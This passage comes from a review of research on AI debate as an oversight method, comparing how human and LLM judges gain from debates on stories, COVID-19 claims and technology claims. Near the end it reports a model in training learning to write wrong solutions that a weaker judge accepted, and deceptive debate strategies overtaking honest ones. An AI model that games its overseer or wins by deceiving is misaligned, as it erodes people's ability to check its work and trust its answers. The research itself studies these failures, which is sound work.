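Khan and colleagues later used GPT-4 to judge the debates between people. GPT-4 and the human judges read the same arguments, which no LLM had selected. GPT-4 was more accurate in debate than in consultancy, and it agreed with the human judges much more often in debate. But Khan and colleagues left these results out of their paper and gave no figures, so we don't know whether GPT-4 was less accurate than people. The higher agreement is also weak evidence that GPT-4 and people judged in similar ways, because judges who are usually right will usually agree when a question has only two answers.

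### COVID-19 claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) wanted judges with strong prior beliefs. People rarely care who is right about a science-fiction story, so the study used 121 claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds over whether a claim was true. They could cite web pages from a pool that included both reliable sources and misinformation, but the judge could not open the pages. Judges could question the debaters and gave a verdict before and after the debate.

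Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views, and the other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. All 68 judged consultancies first. The researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. They completed 448 debate sessions. This practice and selection probably raised the human score in debate.

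Human accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in consultancy. The 7-point gain in debate is a quarter of the gain Khan and colleagues measured. People with mainstream views and people with sceptical views gained equally.

As judges, GPT-4o scored 69.8% and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored 70.7%. By a rough calculation, the difference between people and GPT-4o has a margin of error of about 5 points if the 448 sessions were independent, or 10 if each claim counts only once. Either way, a human lead of 12 points on these claims is unlikely.

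It is harder to tell whether people or Qwen gained more from the debates, because Rahman and colleagues give before-and-after percentages only for people. They write that debates "sometimes" made Qwen more accurate than it was without them, which suggests that Qwen's gain was small.

GPT-4o and the human judges gave the same verdict on 67.9% of the claims in debate. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time and make unrelated mistakes would agree on 58%, so people and GPT-4o tended to find the same claims hard. If the accuracies and the agreement rate cover the same sessions, only the person was right in about 16% of cases, only GPT-4o in another 16%, and neither in 14%. Some of these disagreements may come from differences between the debates rather than the judges, because the researchers ran new debates on the same claims for the LLM judges.

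GPT-4o judged much more accurately when Rahman and colleagues told it to judge as a particular person. They gave it the age, gender, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of a human participant, and its accuracy rose to 78.5%. The debaters knew this persona and could tailor their arguments to it, but this explains little of the improvement, since accuracy was still 77.3% when they didn't know it. GPT-4o's agreement with people's verdicts in debate was 66.1% with personas, slightly lower than without them. It is unclear why the personas helped, especially as half of them came from people who rejected mainstream views.

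### Technology claims with no hidden text

Carro, Mester and colleagues used no hidden text in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a study from October 2026. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten technologies that most people know little about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement for three rounds of up to 100 words each. Judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. The study had 507 human participants in five experiments, 92 of them in the main debate experiment. Each person judged a single debate.

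One pair of statements is about American policy in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one is that it funded exploratory research and then decided such flights were not viable. In the sample debate, one side describes Concorde's commercial service, and the other replies, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Without verified quotes, a judge who has never heard of Concorde must decide which side to believe, but an LLM judge was probably trained on text about Concorde.

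The LLM judges therefore started with much higher accuracy. The table shows accuracy before and after debate. For the last column, the researchers "primed" the LLM judges by assigning half of them a true belief about the technology and the other half a false one.

| Judge | Not primed | Primed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% → 57.6% | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
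| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% → 62.8% | 53.1% → 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% → 58.6% | 63.1% → 43.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% → 47.5% | 44.2% → 39.8% |

Without priming, the five larger models scored at least 20 points higher than people after a debate. But people gained 16 points, while GPT-5.2, the LLM that improved most, gained less than 6. The three small models did worse after a debate than before it, mainly because they favoured whichever argument came first.

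The larger models' gains look bigger as a share of the errors they started with. Debate removed 37% of GPT-5.2's errors and 43% of Gemini 3 Flash's, compared with 28% of people's, although the Gemini result could be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4's errors increased by more than a third with debate.

### How strong is the human result?

Of the 92 people, 38 (41.3%) were right before the debate and 53 (57.6%) were right afterwards. The 95% interval for the final figure runs from about 47% to 67%, so their accuracy after the debate wasn't clearly better than guessing.

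The main debate group also started with unusually low accuracy. Carro and colleagues balanced each group between people with true and false general beliefs about the technology, and wrote the false statements to fit the false beliefs. This design kept starting accuracy down, but the other four groups still began between 50% and 52%. The main debate group started 9 points lower, probably by chance, which left it more room to improve.

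The consultancy group's accuracy started at 51.3% and ended at 48.8%. Final accuracy differed by only 9 points between the two protocols, with an interval of roughly −6 to 24.

The way people changed their minds is better evidence that debate helped. In the debate group, 19 of the 54 people who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one (35%), while only 4 of the 38 who started with the right answer abandoned it (11%). In consultancy, people switched about equally often whether they started out right (44%) or wrong (41%). A low starting score alone would not make people so much more likely to give up wrong answers than right ones.

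Two other groups also read debates and gave a verdict before discussing them with anyone. When they are combined with the main group, the accuracy of all 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with an interval of about 53% to 64% for the final figure. This estimate is more reliable than the main group's alone, and it suggests that people ended somewhat above chance but far below the 88% in Khan et al.'s experiment.

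Several differences could explain why people did so much worse than in the earlier experiment. Khan and colleagues trained and screened their judges for weeks and gave them verified quotes. Carro and colleagues recruited people online to judge one debate each, with no way to check the debaters' claims. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements themselves without having experts verify them, so some answers marked as correct could be wrong.

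### Judges with false beliefs

The LLM judges already knew most of the answers, which left few mistakes for a debate to correct, so Carro and colleagues primed them with false beliefs. A typical one was that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. After priming, most of the models started near 50%, as intended.

Debate helped people with false beliefs more than it helped LLM judges prompted to hold them. People's accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%. Among the LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1% and GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. When prompted with a true belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 86.4% to 99.5%, so debate moved it further towards whichever belief the prompt had given it.

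These results may reflect how models follow instructions more than how they weigh arguments. The prompt told the judge to answer from the assigned perspective, but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may have interpreted these instructions as contradictory. A model that has learned about Concorde and must pretend otherwise may also judge a debate differently from a person who has never heard of it.

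Priming also made the models' confidence misleading. When Claude Sonnet 4 had a false belief, it was more confident in its wrong answers than in its correct ones. Human confidence was more useful, since keeping only verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 raised human accuracy from 61% to 74%. This matches Khan et al.'s finding that people's confidence was a better guide than GPT-4-Turbo's. However, the judges in the COVID-19 study were overconfident even in debates, whereas Khan et al.'s were underconfident.

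### Why people gained more in one study and not the other

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when judges have to revise a belief they already hold. In Khan et al.'s experiment, neither people nor GPT-4-Turbo had seen the story, so both lacked information. On the technology claims, only people did.

On this account, people gained more because they knew less at the start, not because they are better at judging arguments. This explanation fits the unprimed models well, but it cannot fully account for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy was almost the same at the start and then moved in opposite directions.

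Carro and colleagues also consider whether debate works best when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to Claude Opus 4.5 to learn much from it, and the small models may have been too weak to evaluate its arguments. They call this explanation tentative because they did not directly vary the difference in ability. Human judges don't fit it well, since they presumably knew the least relative to the debaters but still benefited from debate.

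### Studies with only LLM judges

Other researchers have tested whether LLM judges gain from debate when nothing is hidden from the judge. These studies have no human judges, so they can't show whether there is a gap between human and LLM judges, but they help explain why LLM gains vary so much.

In 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues extended debate beyond hidden stories to tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge could see the whole problem. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarises their results as showing that debate on these tasks was not significantly better than asking the weak judge directly. Khan and colleagues had met the same difficulty before they hid the story from the judge.

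More recent models can sometimes benefit from debate without hidden information. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only in pairings where the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's claims.

In one successful pairing, Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Alone, the judge solved 12.5% of the puzzles and the stronger model solved 62.5%. The judge scored 14 points higher with debate than with consultancy, on a measure that equally weights recognising correct and incorrect answers. Across the successful pairings, judges mainly became better at rejecting wrong answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B gained almost nothing as a judge of the larger gpt-oss-120B, because the critic was hardly better than the judge at spotting wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues treat the rule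 as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings.

A judge's accuracy can also change when developers use its verdicts to train another model. In the experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, decided which mathematical solutions to reward. Without a critic, the model being trained learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. When the researchers trained a critic alongside the model, with a word limit, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was about 2 percentage points higher (74.7% against 72.6%), and it kept that accuracy as training continued. In this setting, debate helped mainly by slowing the judge's decline, which a single test before and after a debate would not show. The researchers did not test whether human judges would stay reliable under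 the same pressure.

### Has anyone repeated the original comparison?

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) came closest. Its debaters could read a QuALITY story that the LLM judge could not. The researchers improved the debaters' instructions instead of choosing among 16 arguments. They started with 35 debating strategies in seven styles, such as rational argument and emotional appeal, and ran tournaments between debaters using them. After each round, they dropped the worst half in most styles, and an LLM wrote new variants of the rest.

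In one of Reedi and colleagues' runs, on ten questions, judges were more accurate when the debaters used higher-rated strategies, with a correlation of 0.89. This agrees with Khan et al.'s finding that judges are more accurate when debaters are more persuasive. But one of the seven styles was deliberately inept, and including it probably strengthened the correlation. In another run, deceptive strategies overtook rational ones in the last two generations, so the most persuasive style was not always the most honest. The study had no human judges.

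Nobody seems to have published a test of LLM judges from 2025 or 2026 on the transcripts from Khan et al.'s human trial, although the transcripts are public. Such a test would first need a naive baseline for the new judges, because they might answer from their training data instead of relying on the debate. Michael and colleagues warned in 2023 that the stories the debates are about are probably in GPT-4's training data.
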